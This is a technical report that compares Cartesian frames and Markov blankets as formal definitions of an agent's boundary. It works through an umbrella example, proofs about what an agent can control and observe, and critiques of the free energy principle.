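# Cartesian Frames and Markov Blankets as Definitions of an Agent's Boundary

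## What a definition of an agent's boundary has to do

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually in pursuit of a goal. People and chess programs qualify, and many authors also count bacteria. The surroundings are the agent's environment, and the boundary is whatever separates the agent from its environment. Researchers formally define this boundary in two main ways. A Cartesian frame, which Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2020, splits the ways the world could go into what the agent could choose and what the environment could be. A Markov blanket is a set of variables given which the inside of a thing is statistically independent of the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use Markov blankets in active inference, their general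 theory of perception and action.

On the classic account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) assembles from Euclid and Aristotle, a thing's boundary is the extremity beyond which none of its parts lie. This does not help much in defining an agent's boundary, because people roughly agree on which parts belong to an apple but dispute which belong to an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can count as part of the body that senses and acts, or as another object in the environment.

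### The interface that standard models take for granted

Most theory of learning agents fixes the agent's boundary at the start and never returns to it. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual definitions for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. An interface is a pair of sets, one containing at least two actions and the other at least one observation. A history is a sequence of actions and observations. An environment is any function from a history and the latest action to probabilities for the next observation, and an agent is any function from a history to probabilities for the next action. Both definitions take the interface as given and name what is on either side of it. Because an agent is just a function, two machines that compute the same function are the same agent, and the definition gives that agent no location,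 body or parts.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this kind of agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. The embedded-agent problem is how an agent like Emmy can make choices, learn, and trust later versions of herself. The problem involves the boundary most directly when the world contains copies of the agent. If a second robot runs Emmy's code and has had her experiences, whether her decision controls one robot or two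 depends on where she draws the line around "herself".

The same difficulty arises in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not itself computable, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, an environment that contains another AIXI is not among those it considers.

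One option is to drop the boundary and have the agent treat its own actions as more data. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its actions and observations from a single distribution, as one long string. Ordinary AIXI easily learns a very simple environment that returns each action as the next observation. For joint AIXI in the same environment, they prove that there is a sequence of actions on which the probability it assigns to the whole correct run of observations converges to zero. This result is limited, because an adversary picks the sequence, joint AIXI might never produce it, and rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments. Still, it suggests that the distinction between actions and observations matters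 even in an environment this simple.

### What to ask for

A good definition of an agent's boundary would let us work out what the agent can do and learn, find the agent in a description that does not mention it, follow it over time, and tell when something has interfered with it. No existing model clearly does all of this, and some researchers would not accept every requirement.

It can be hard to say what an agent's outputs are. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) raises the question of whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. The same problem arises for artificial learners. Abel and colleagues discuss an example from Jiang in which a neural network processes a learner's observations. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment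 Boundary* (2019) shows that this choice generally changes the optimal value function, meaning the best long-run reward obtainable after each action. Yet many algorithms run identically wherever the theorist draws the boundary. A claim about what the agent can achieve may therefore partly reflect where the boundary was drawn.

Memory doesn't reliably mark an agent's boundary either. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple learners to reach a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A learner with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path on the ground collected more total reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. The path replaced some of the internal capacity the learner would otherwise have needed. Martin and colleagues keep the standard interface and call this externalized memory, which is reasonable, but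 a definition that stipulates that "the agent's memory" is inside the boundary would have to account for the path.

Finding an agent in a description that does not mention it is harder. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, poses the problem for worlds like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells. The same rule applies everywhere on the grid and sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule makes no reference to agents and determines everything that happens, so it is unclear in what sense a pattern on the grid could *do* anything. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, propose roughly that a pattern acts at a given moment if there is another possible history in which the surroundings at that moment are exactly the same, a pattern occupies the same cells, and what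 it turns into next is different. In a world with chance in it, this definition counts some random events as actions. Biehl and Polani accept this and rely on a separate criterion for which patterns count as entities to exclude those events.

Most of the difficulty lies in that separate criterion. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define the "boundary-space" of any finite patch of such a world as the cells which, together with the patch, determine what the patch will contain next. For one cell of the Game of Life, the boundary-space is its eight neighbours, or a ring two cells wide when predicting two steps ahead. They prove that a program running in a suitable patch relates to the rest of the grid as a standard agent relates to its environment. But every patch has a boundary-space, even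 a patch of empty grid, so having one cannot distinguish agents from other patches.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) instead proposes an experimental test, in which agents are systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example of a system that fails to adapt. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep the air conditioner running as the room gets colder.

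Other papers do not try to derive the agent from the description. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) starts with one random process that covers both agent and environment, then divides it into an external part, an observable part (for a human, surfaces such as eyes and skin) and an autonomous part (muscles and nervous system). *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) goes further and treats the boundary as part of the experimenter's set-up, along with the scale of observation and the time horizon.

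A definition that finds an agent must also keep track of it as it changes. A glider in the Game of Life is a small pattern that moves across the grid. After several steps it occupies none of its original cells, but everyone still calls it the same glider. Living cells likewise exchange their molecules and remain the same cells. Biehl turns such observations into a rule for judging definitions: if some agents are known to do something, a definition of entities must allow it, though it need not require it of every entity. By this rule, a definition has to allow for things that have many parts, that swap those parts, and that might have been elsewhere or never existed. Biehl concludes that an entity cannot in general be a fixed set of variables and has to be a pattern of values. The evidence for the last of the three properties in real organisms is indirect, since nobody can observe histories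 that did not happen. Biehl argues from the symmetry of physical law that a fish in one aquarium could equally have been in another just like it. The rule is easy to apply, since one good counterexample is enough to reject a definition.

Of these demands, the standard model is worst at accounting for interference. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. Its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, stays fixed whatever happens on the screen. In such a model, the environment can only send the agent observations and cannot tamper with it. Real agents depend on their environments for resources, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists spying, manipulation and damage as things those environments can do to them.

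Orseau and Ring went to the other extreme, modeling the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful, and their doubt seems fair when it comes to interference. If the environment computes every change in the agent, then a weather report that changes someone's mind and an operation that rewrites it are the same kind of event. A definition needs to specify which channels into the agent are proper in order to distinguish the two.

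### The umbrella example and the basic concepts

This report uses a small example to compare frames and blankets. The variable R is 1 if it rains and 0 if it is dry, each with probability 1/2. A sensor P copies R, a memory V copies P, and an umbrella decision A copies V, where 1 means taking the umbrella. Each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others.

A possible world is one complete way things could go, usually a whole history. Here it is a value for each of the four variables, so the set W of possible worlds has sixteen members. A joint distribution gives each world a probability, which is one half for the coin, multiplied by 0.9 for each correct copy and 0.1 for each wrong one. The world in which it rains and every copy is right has probability 0.3645, and the one in which it rains and every copy is wrong (the sensor reads dry, the memory reads rain, the umbrella stays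 at home) has probability 0.0005.

Raising the error rate to 20% changes the probabilities of the sixteen worlds but not the list itself. The list shows only which worlds are possible, so the one-in-2,000 world counts the same as any other.

The distinction matters most for choice. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that knows it will not take some action. The action then has probability zero, so calculating the probability of what would follow from it means dividing zero by zero. But the agent can still treat the action as a possibility and compare it with the others. According to *Agency in Physics* (2020), this is legitimate because describing something as an agent means ignoring some of the physical links that fix its behaviour. For example, the physics of a gas being compressed is the same whether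 an experimenter freely pushes a piston or wind drives a mass of air downhill. If that is right, what an agent "could" do is relative to a description that leaves out some of the causes of its behaviour.

Conditional independence, or screening-off, is a property of probabilities. Z screens off Y from X if, once you know Z, learning X doesn't change the probability of Y. Here, the sensor screens off the memory from the rain. Given rain, the memory reads 1 with probability 0.82. Given that the sensor reads 1, the memory reads 1 with probability 0.9, whether or not it is raining.

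Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. It is the average of log₂ [Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) Pr(y))] over the joint distribution, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Rain and sensor agree with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 if they were independent, so their mutual information is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. A sensor that is right nine times in ten therefore provides only about half of the one bit needed to know whether it is raining. The rain's mutual information is 0.32 bits with the memory and 0.20 bits with the decision.

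A causal graph adds arrows from each variable to the ones it acts on directly, here R → P → V → A. Levine treats each arrow as a local mechanism. Intervening on a variable replaces its mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Seeing the agent take the umbrella raises the probability of rain from 50% to 75.6%, but forcing the agent to take it leaves the probability at 50%. The joint distribution alone does not determine the arrows. The reversed graph A → V → P → R, with a coin toss setting A and the same error rate at each copy, gives the same sixteen probabilities.

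Cartesian frames define the boundary by which combinations of the agent's options and the environment's options are possible, whereas Markov blankets define it by which variables carry information about which others.

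## The boundary as a factorization: Cartesian frames

Decision theorists often represent a choice as a table. Each row is something the agent might do, each column is a state its surroundings might be in, and each cell holds the outcome. A Cartesian frame is such a table with possible worlds in the cells. In the talk slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function from A × E to W. A holds the agent's options, E holds the environment's options, and a · e is the world that results from option a in environment e. The definition has no other parts, so it doesn't include time, probabilities, goals, or a physical object that the agent is made of.

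Accounts of what A contains differ slightly. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes its members as ways the agent can choose to be, so one member might be a policy for an entire life. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, calls them acts and follows Richard Jeffrey in defining an act as a proposition the agent can make true if it pleases. The mathematics is the same either way, and mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces.

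The umbrella example had sixteen worlds, because it tracked a sensor and a memory as well as the rain and the umbrella. Ignoring the sensor and the memory leaves four: umbrella in the rain (ur), umbrella in the dry (ud), no umbrella in the rain (nr) and no umbrella in the dry (nd). An agent that decides without any information about the weather has this frame:

| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| take it | ur | ud |
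| leave it | nr | nd |

Each of the four worlds appears exactly once, so the worlds correspond one-to-one with the combinations of an option and a state of the weather. This is a factorization in the strict sense.

Now let the agent see the weather first. Its options become policies, and there are four of them:

| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| always take it | ur | ud |
| always leave it | nr | nd |
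| take it only in rain | ur | nd |
| take it only in the dry | nr | ud |

The table has eight cells but still only four worlds, so each world appears twice. Someone who learns that the agent is standing in the rain under an umbrella can't tell whether its policy was "always" or "only in rain", so the product A × E no longer matches W one to one. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* allows for this in a footnote, describing the product as projecting onto the world "not necessarily injectively". Some members of W may also be missing from the table. A frame therefore need not be a strict factorization, even though it splits the world into an agent's part and an environment's part.

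The second table doesn't distinguish basic options from policies built out of them. One could start with taking and leaving and build the other two options from those. One could equally start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite", and build "always take it" by matching in the rain and doing the opposite in the dry.

### Duplicates, duals and coarser worlds

Suppose someone adds a row for taking the umbrella in the left hand and another for taking it in the right. W doesn't record hands, so the two rows are identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as the same act because they lead to the same outcomes, and they treat identical columns the same way. Keeping only one copy of each row and column gives the frame's biextensional collapse. Two frames are equivalent if their collapses differ only in their labels. The number of options listed therefore means little until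 the duplicates are removed.

Whether two rows or two columns differ depends on how much detail W contains. A function that maps each detailed world to a less detailed one, applied to every cell, gives a coarser description. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a snack, who can ask for chocolate or not. There are four environments: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds specify which snack the person gets, all four columns are different. If they specify only how much the person enjoys it, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, columns that differ only in the fruit become identical. This leaves two distinct columns, one with chocolate available and one without.

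Going from a coarse world to a detailed one is harder, because one coarse world can correspond to many detailed ones. The statistician Leonard Savage had already raised the related problem of what guarantees that the best act in a small model of a decision is still the best in a larger one. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help with this problem, but do not solve it.

A frame also has a dual, which swaps the agent and the environment. The dual of (A, E, ·) is (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e, so the rows of the table become columns. In the dual of the first umbrella frame, the weather is the agent, with rain and dry as its options, and the umbrella is part of the environment. This is an equally good frame, because the mathematics doesn't mark either side as the one that is really an agent. The swap is familiar from game theory, where either player can be the row player. It is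 stranger here, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says that giving the environment a utility function would be "a bit weird".

### What an agent can control and observe

In this theory, a fact is the set S of worlds in which it is true. For example, "the agent has an umbrella" is the set {ur, ud}. An agent can ensure S if it has an option a such that a · e is in S for every e in E, meaning a whole row of the table lies inside S. It can prevent S if a whole row lies outside S. If it can do both, S is controllable.

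The agent with no information about the weather controls only whether it has an umbrella. The agent that sees the weather also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, because the third row lies inside {ur, nd} and the fourth lies outside it. Seeing the weather gives the agent more control without giving it any new physical actions.

Observation is the ability to make a choice depend on a fact. An agent can observe S if, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁, it has an option a that amounts to "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁". In full, for every e in E,

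- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

The second umbrella agent can observe rain because, for any two of its policies, following one in the rain and the other in the dry is also one of its policies. The first agent can't observe rain because "take the umbrella in the rain, leave it in the dry" is not one of its two rows.

The repeated worlds in the second table are necessary for the agent to observe anything nontrivial. Suppose that the agent has at least two options and every cell of the frame holds a different world. Each world then appears in only one row, so an option that matches a row in even one column must be that row. So no option can copy one row in some columns and a different row in others, and the agent can observe only trivial facts, which are true in every world the frame can produce or in none of them. A strict factorization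 therefore can't describe an agent that chooses based on what it sees.

It also follows that adding detail to the worlds can make a fact unobservable. Suppose the worlds also record whether the agent looked out of the window, and that it looks only when its policy depends on the weather. There are now eight worlds, and each appears exactly once in the second table. The agent can no longer observe rain. To combine "always take it" with "always leave it", it would need a policy that takes the umbrella in the rain and leaves it in the dry, without looking in either case, and no row does that. If we stop recording whether it looked, rain is observable again. The general result, which *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* lists among the topics of its sequel, is that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the fact. This is a reasonable consequence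 of defining observation through outcomes, but it means that a modeller can make a fact observable to an agent by leaving detail out of the worlds.

No fact can be both controllable and observable, provided that the environment has at least one option. Garrabrant's proof is short. Suppose S is both, and pick any e in E. Because the agent can prevent S, it has an option a₀ for which a₀ · e is outside S. Because it can ensure S, it has an option a₁ for which a₁ · e is inside S. Since S is observable, there must also be an option a that means "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁". Now consider the world a · e. If it is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such option and S cannot be both. ∎

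The impossible option is like resolving to leave the umbrella at home if you take it and to take it if you leave it at home. If E is empty, there is no e to pick, so every fact is trivially both controllable and observable as long as the agent has at least one option.

The proof uses only one column, so it establishes the stronger result that if S is observable, each column must lie wholly inside S or wholly outside it. This means the environment alone determines whether S is true. That isn't enough to make S observable, because in the first umbrella table the weather alone determines whether it rains, and the agent still can't observe it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes the incompatibility as a hint of an arrow of time, with observable facts coming "before" controllable ones, even though a frame doesn't represent time.

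Two extreme frames show how far this meaning of "observe" is from the ordinary one. A powerless bystander has one option and four columns, one for each umbrella world. It controls nothing, but it can observe all sixteen sets of worlds, because every conditional policy selects its only option. If the agent and the weather form a single team, the frame has four rows and one column. The team controls every set except the two trivial ones, which are all it can observe. The definition concerns what a choice can depend on and doesn't require any information to reach the agent. Giving an agent more options can therefore reduce what it observes. An agent that can only take the umbrella observes rain in this empty sense, but no longer does once it can also leave the umbrella behind.

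### One meteor, or one faulty sensor

Garrabrant adds a third column to the second umbrella table, for an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every cell in that column holds the same new world, m:

| | rain | dry | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| always take it | ur | ud | m |
| always leave it | nr | nd | m |
| take it only in rain | ur | nd | m |
| take it only in the dry | nr | ud | m |

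The agent now controls nothing, because controlling a fact requires being able to both ensure it and prevent it. Every row contains m, so the agent can ensure only facts that are true in m and prevent only facts that are false in m, and no fact is both. The agent can still ensure some facts, such as {ur, ud, m}, the fact that it has an umbrella unless there is a meteor. It also counts as observing the meteor, even though the agent never exists in the world where the meteor strikes, because all its options have the same result there.

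*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions two ways to soften this result. One is to treat everything the agent can ensure as its output, whether or not the agent can also prevent it. The other is to assume that no meteor strikes. The paper prefers to keep controllables because they have other convenient properties. Neither alternative is hard to apply to a single meteor, but real agents face an open-ended list of unlikely disasters, and someone has to decide which ones to leave out of the frame. A frame contains no probabilities on which to base that decision.

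The sensor from the umbrella example causes the same problem for observation. It is wrong 10% of the time, so the environment has four options: rain or dry, each with a correct or an incorrect reading. The agent can take the umbrella, leave it, follow the sensor or defy it. If the worlds record only the rain and the umbrella, this agent controls exactly what the agent with no sensor controls, and neither can observe rain. No option guarantees that the agent takes the umbrella if and only if it rains, not even following the sensor, since the reading might be wrong. If the worlds also record the reading, the agent can observe the reading but still not the rain. The same would be true of a sensor that failed once in a billion readings. Measured with probabilities, however, the 90% sensor carries about half a bit of information about the rain. Frames capture exactly what an agent could guarantee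 or respond to without fail, but they leave out everything it could do only fairly reliably.

### Dividing objects and factoring states

A frame splits up possibilities, whereas most people would draw an agent's boundary around a piece of matter. Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, sets out how the two are related. Imagine a world made of objects, such as atoms or the cells of a grid, each of which can be in various states. One can divide the list of objects into those inside the agent and those outside. That is a partition. One can also take the set of all states the whole world could be in and write it as a product of the agent's states and the environment's states. That is a factorization. (The essay uses "frame" for a factorization of this kind, which is stricter than the definition of 2020.)

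Every partition of the objects into two groups gives a factorization. A state of the world specifies a state for each object, so it can be written as a pair, with one entry for each group. Any state of one group can occur with any state of the other, so the two factors are independent in terms of what is possible. This independence doesn't involve probabilities.

The converse fails even in a very small world. Suppose two robots each turn left or right, which gives four states. We can write these as a product of the first robot's turn and the second robot's turn, which corresponds to a partition of the robots. But we can also use the first robot's turn and whether the second robot turns the same way. Each combination again picks out exactly one state. For example, "left" and "same" means that both turn left, while "left" and "different" means that the first turns left and the second turns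 right. But whether the robots turn the same way is a relation between them, not the state of any robot or group of robots.

This second factorization is the useful one if both robots run the same program, like Emmy and her copy in Demski and Garrabrant's example. Let the agent's option be the program's output, which the first robot always follows, and let the environment determine whether the second robot follows it or does the opposite. Changing the agent's option while the environment stays fixed then makes both robots turn the other way. In the factorization by robots, it turns only one. Putting both robots inside the agent doesn't help either, because two of the agent's four states would have the robots turning in different directions. A factor of the states can easily describe one choice that has effects in two places, which a group of objects can't.

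That is Garrabrant's main reason for preferring factorizations. An algorithm can run on many machines, a gene has copies in many bodies, and a meme (an idea or habit that spreads by imitation) is in no particular set of atoms. A physical organism also extends beyond its own atoms when something in its environment is predicting it, because the prediction depends on the organism's choice but is located elsewhere. Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones. If so, a definition restricted to particular pieces of matter would miss more and more of the important agents.

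*Boundaries vs Frames* also argues that starting from a list of objects is "starting with half the problem already done", since picking out small objects and picking out large ones are similar tasks. It adds that this argument is weaker than it sounds, which seems right. For a bacterium or a country, physics provides a usable list of parts. A partition of those parts then gives the agent a location and something to count, which a factor like "whether they do the same" cannot. Factorizations matter most where there is no such list or where there are several competing ones. By 2022, Garrabrant doubted that there is one true factorization underlying them all.

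Andrew Critch, who was then developing a definition of boundaries from Markov blankets, agreed with the distinction but not the vocabulary. Critch wanted "boundary" to cover things like social boundaries, which have no simple description in terms of particles, and proposed "partition" and "factorization" for the two constructions. Garrabrant accepted this.

### What frames gain and what they leave open

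The first advantage of frames is that they represent an agent's possible actions without needing their probabilities. An agent certain it won't take some action would divide by zero if it conditioned on that action. In a frame, that action is another row, so the agent can read off its outcome in each environment.

Frames also make it less urgent to decide what counts as an agent's output. If a speaker can make certain words heard by moving their mouth, then the speaker can ensure both the movement and the words, along with everything that follows logically from them. Similarly for inputs, an agent that can observe two facts can also observe whether both are true and whether at least one is, so the theory needn't separate sense data from what follows from them. The standard model of reinforcement learning, by contrast, begins by fixing an action set and an observation set.

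The greatest advantage is probably that one set of worlds can have many frames at once. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation, which is a single agent for some purposes and a collection of departments and people for others. A personal assistant might be part of both the sales department and the corporation, but not of the finance department. Each of these agents has its own frame, with everyone else in its environment, and the frames can overlap. "Cartesian Frames" defines precisely when one agent is a subagent of another, so we can ask how much a group's success depends on a few members with different values. That question can't be stated in a standard agent–environment model, which has only one boundary.

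Because of this freedom, almost anything qualifies as a frame. With two options, two environments and the four umbrella worlds, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to fill in the table, and all 256 are Cartesian frames. Even if we require a strict factorization and ignore the labels on the rows and columns, six remain. The agent may choose whether there is an umbrella, whether it rains, or whether the two match, and the environment may settle either of the other two. A frame in which the agent chooses whether it rains is a poor description of a person with an umbrella, but the definition doesn't exclude it or rank it below one in which the agent chooses whether there is an umbrella. Once we have chosen a frame, we can use it to work out what the agent can do, but the definition doesn't help us choose one.

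*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* replies that the theory is about what options agents have, and that what an agent does and wants can be added later. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise end by suggesting that someone add probabilities over environments, so that the theory could describe an agent as maximizing expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add than probabilities.

This is a good reply to anyone who wanted a theory of rational choice, since every such theory has to get its list of options from somewhere, but it is less help in finding agents. Utilities and probabilities can be attached to any of the six frames, including the one in which the agent chooses the weather. If that agent prefers rain, it has done the best thing available on every wet day. To exclude this frame, we would need evidence about how the system behaves when circumstances change. The weather would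 presumably fail the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because it would rain just as often if rain had different effects. But that test depends on causal experiments, and a table of possible worlds doesn't contain their results.

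## The boundary as statistical screening-off: Markov blankets in active inference

A Markov blanket is defined from variables and their joint probabilities, so it doesn't require a list of the agent's options. A Cartesian frame does require one, and the theory of Cartesian frames doesn't determine which list is right.

### Pearl's definition

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are graphs of arrows that never form a loop. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows into) and the other parents of its children. Given the values of all these, the rest of the graph provides no further information about the variable. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), some authors call any set with this property a Markov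 blanket and call only the smallest such set a "Markov boundary".

In the umbrella example, R → P → V → A, the memory V has one parent, the sensor P, and one child, the decision A. The memory and the rain share about 0.32 bits. If the sensor reads 1, rain and memory take the values (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Each of these is a probability for the rain times a probability for the memory, so every logarithm in the formula for mutual information is log₂ 1, or zero. The same happens when the sensor reads 0, so the memory and the rain share 0 bits once we know P.

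The least obvious part of the definition is the other parents of a variable's children. We can illustrate it by adding a fifth variable, W, for whether the agent gets wet, which happens when it rains and there is no umbrella. W has two parents, R and A, so the blanket of R now includes A as well as P and W. If we know the agent stayed dry, whether there was an umbrella affects our guess about the rain. Two causes that were unrelated become informative about each other when we learn their common effect, which statisticians call a collider.

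The same five variables show why an agent's boundary needs an outgoing part. Suppose the memory is inside and both R and W are outside. The sensor alone no longer separates inside from outside. If it reads rain, the agent gets wet with probability 0.09 when the memory reads rain and 0.81 when the memory reads dry. If we also know whether the agent took the umbrella, the memory makes no difference to the probability, which is zero if the agent took it and 0.9 if the agent left it at home. The blanket between inside and outside is therefore P and A together.

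### Four kinds of state

Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) extends Pearl's idea from graphs to physical systems and divides their states into four kinds. External states (η) are the environment, and internal states (μ) are the inside of the thing. Sensory states (s) carry influence inward and active states (a) carry it outward, and together they form the blanket. In the umbrella example, the rain and the wetness are external states, the memory is the internal state, the sensor is the sensory state and the decision is the active state. For a single cell, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) suggests the contents of the cell as internal states, the membrane as sensory states and the actin filaments beneath it as active states.

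Physical things push back on whatever pushes them, so a graph of their influences has loops, and Pearl's recipe of parents and children doesn't carry over directly. Friston and his colleagues use noisy equations of motion instead:

- dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) + ω_η
- ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) + ω_s
- da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) + ω_a
- dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω_μ

Each f is a flow, the part of the motion that the current state determines, and each ω is random noise. Internal states do not appear in the first two flows and external states do not appear in the last two, so internal and external states cannot directly affect each other. Internal states also cannot directly affect sensory states, nor can external states directly affect active ones.

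The other half of the definition is the independence condition:

p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) p(μ | s, a)

Here p is usually the steady-state distribution, which means that the system's state keeps changing but the probability of finding it in any given state stays constant. A blanket in this sense is a state blanket, because it concerns the four kinds of state at a single moment.

These equations keep the same form if we swap η with μ and s with a. So a Markov blanket, like a Cartesian frame, has a dual in which the thing and its environment exchange roles.

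### The claim about inference

The free energy principle is a further claim about systems that have a blanket. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sets out the argument, which starts with a system that has a blanket and keeps itself in a steady state. The system's average motion can be written in terms of the slope of the steady-state probabilities, and the blanket is supposed to allow this for the internal states without mentioning the external ones. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a distribution over external states, so we can pair the two and treat the internal state as representing a distribution q(η), a "belief" about the outside. The internal states then appear, on average, to reduce the variational free energy F = −log p(s, a) + D, where D measures how far q(η) is from the correct distribution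 p(η | s, a) and is never negative. Statisticians minimize this quantity when exact inference is too hard, so the conclusion is that anything with a blanket and a steady state can be described as inferring what lies outside it. Active inference extends this to action, which changes the outside so that the blanket's states become less surprising.

One can accept the boundary and reject this conclusion. In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) call anything with a blanket a particle, but call it a cognitive particle only if its internal paths also encode beliefs about external ones. Under earlier definitions, every particle was cognitive.

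### Why missing links are not enough

Friston's 2013 version of the theory defined the blanket by the equations of motion, while later versions defined it by the independence condition. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) proved that neither condition implies the other. Their examples are linear systems with one variable of each kind. Each variable has independent noise and tends to return to zero.

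In the first example, the forbidden links are all absent and every permitted link has strength −2/3. The external and internal variables should be independent once the blanket is fixed, but at steady state they still have a correlation of about 0.15. In the second example, all four forbidden links are present with a strength of about −0.08, yet the external and internal variables are exactly independent given the blanket because the direct and indirect influences happen to cancel.

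The second example, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), is an engineering account that still defines the blanket by independence between states. It incorrectly says that this independence ensures there is no direct coupling between the agent and its environment.

A small change to the umbrella example shows how the first kind of failure can arise. Suppose it either rains all day or not at all. The sensor takes one reading in the morning and another at noon, each wrong 10% of the time, and the memory copies the morning reading with the usual error. Rain can affect the memory only through the sensor. If the sensor reads rain at noon, the probability of rain is 98% when the memory reads rain and 66% when it reads dry. The sensor's present state does not screen off the memory from the rain because the memory retains information about the morning reading that the sensor has since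 lost.

Biehl and colleagues also found that three of the six steps in the 2013 argument for inference fail, even in systems that meet both blanket conditions. One step drops terms from the internal and active flows that need not be zero. Another assumes that there is always a suitable belief q that depends only on the internal state, but such a belief may not exist. A third assumes that if the internal and active states cannot change the gap between q and the correct distribution, the gap must be zero, when it could also be large and constant.

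Newer versions avoid the last two problems by attaching the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. But the blanket alone determines that state, so it is unclear why we should attribute the belief to the inside rather than to the blanket. Biehl and colleagues add that their results don't apply to models that simply assume an agent that minimizes free energy, and don't show that the general idea is hopeless.

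Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepted that the two conditions are independent and restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both. They then asked what such systems look like. In a steady state, the flow has one part that moves towards more probable states and another, the solenoidal flow, that circulates among equally probable ones. In the simplest case,

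J = (Q − Γ)H

where J lists the direct influences between variables, Γ the strength of the noise, and Q the solenoidal coupling. H is the curvature of −log p. In a Gaussian steady state, a zero in H means that two variables are independent given all the others. If Q were zero and the noise independent, J and H would have zeros in the same places, and a missing link would mean independence. Solenoidal coupling mixes the rows of H, so a missing link no longer guarantees anything.

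Friston and colleagues settle on a form with no solenoidal coupling between the outer pair (external and sensory states) and the inner pair (active and internal states). It allows such coupling within each pair, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air. A stricter form, which Friston had considered in 2013, also removed the coupling within the pairs. Biehl and colleagues proved that under the stricter form the four kinds of state make a chain, external–sensory–active–internal, in which the sensory states cannot act directly on the internal states, which makes "sensory" a strange name for them.

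That leaves the question of how many systems qualify. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems in which every variable returns to its average at the same rate, every variable receives the same amount of independent noise, and the couplings C between variables are weak. They left out the forbidden links and expanded H in powers of C. The entry for external and internal states is zero to first order. To second order, with one variable of each kind and noise of variance ς², it is

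H_ημ ≈ −(C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa) / 4ς²

C_ηs is how strongly the sensory state acts on the external state, and the other terms follow the same convention. Each product is nonzero when one blanket state acts on both the internal and external states. An earlier value of that blanket state influenced both, and its present value does not contain full information about that influence.

Some arrangements make the expression vanish:

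- a circular loop, in which external states act on sensory states, these on internal states, these on active states, and these on external states again;
- two layers of blanket, in which sensory states touch only the outside and active states touch only the inside;
- couplings for which the two products happen to cancel.

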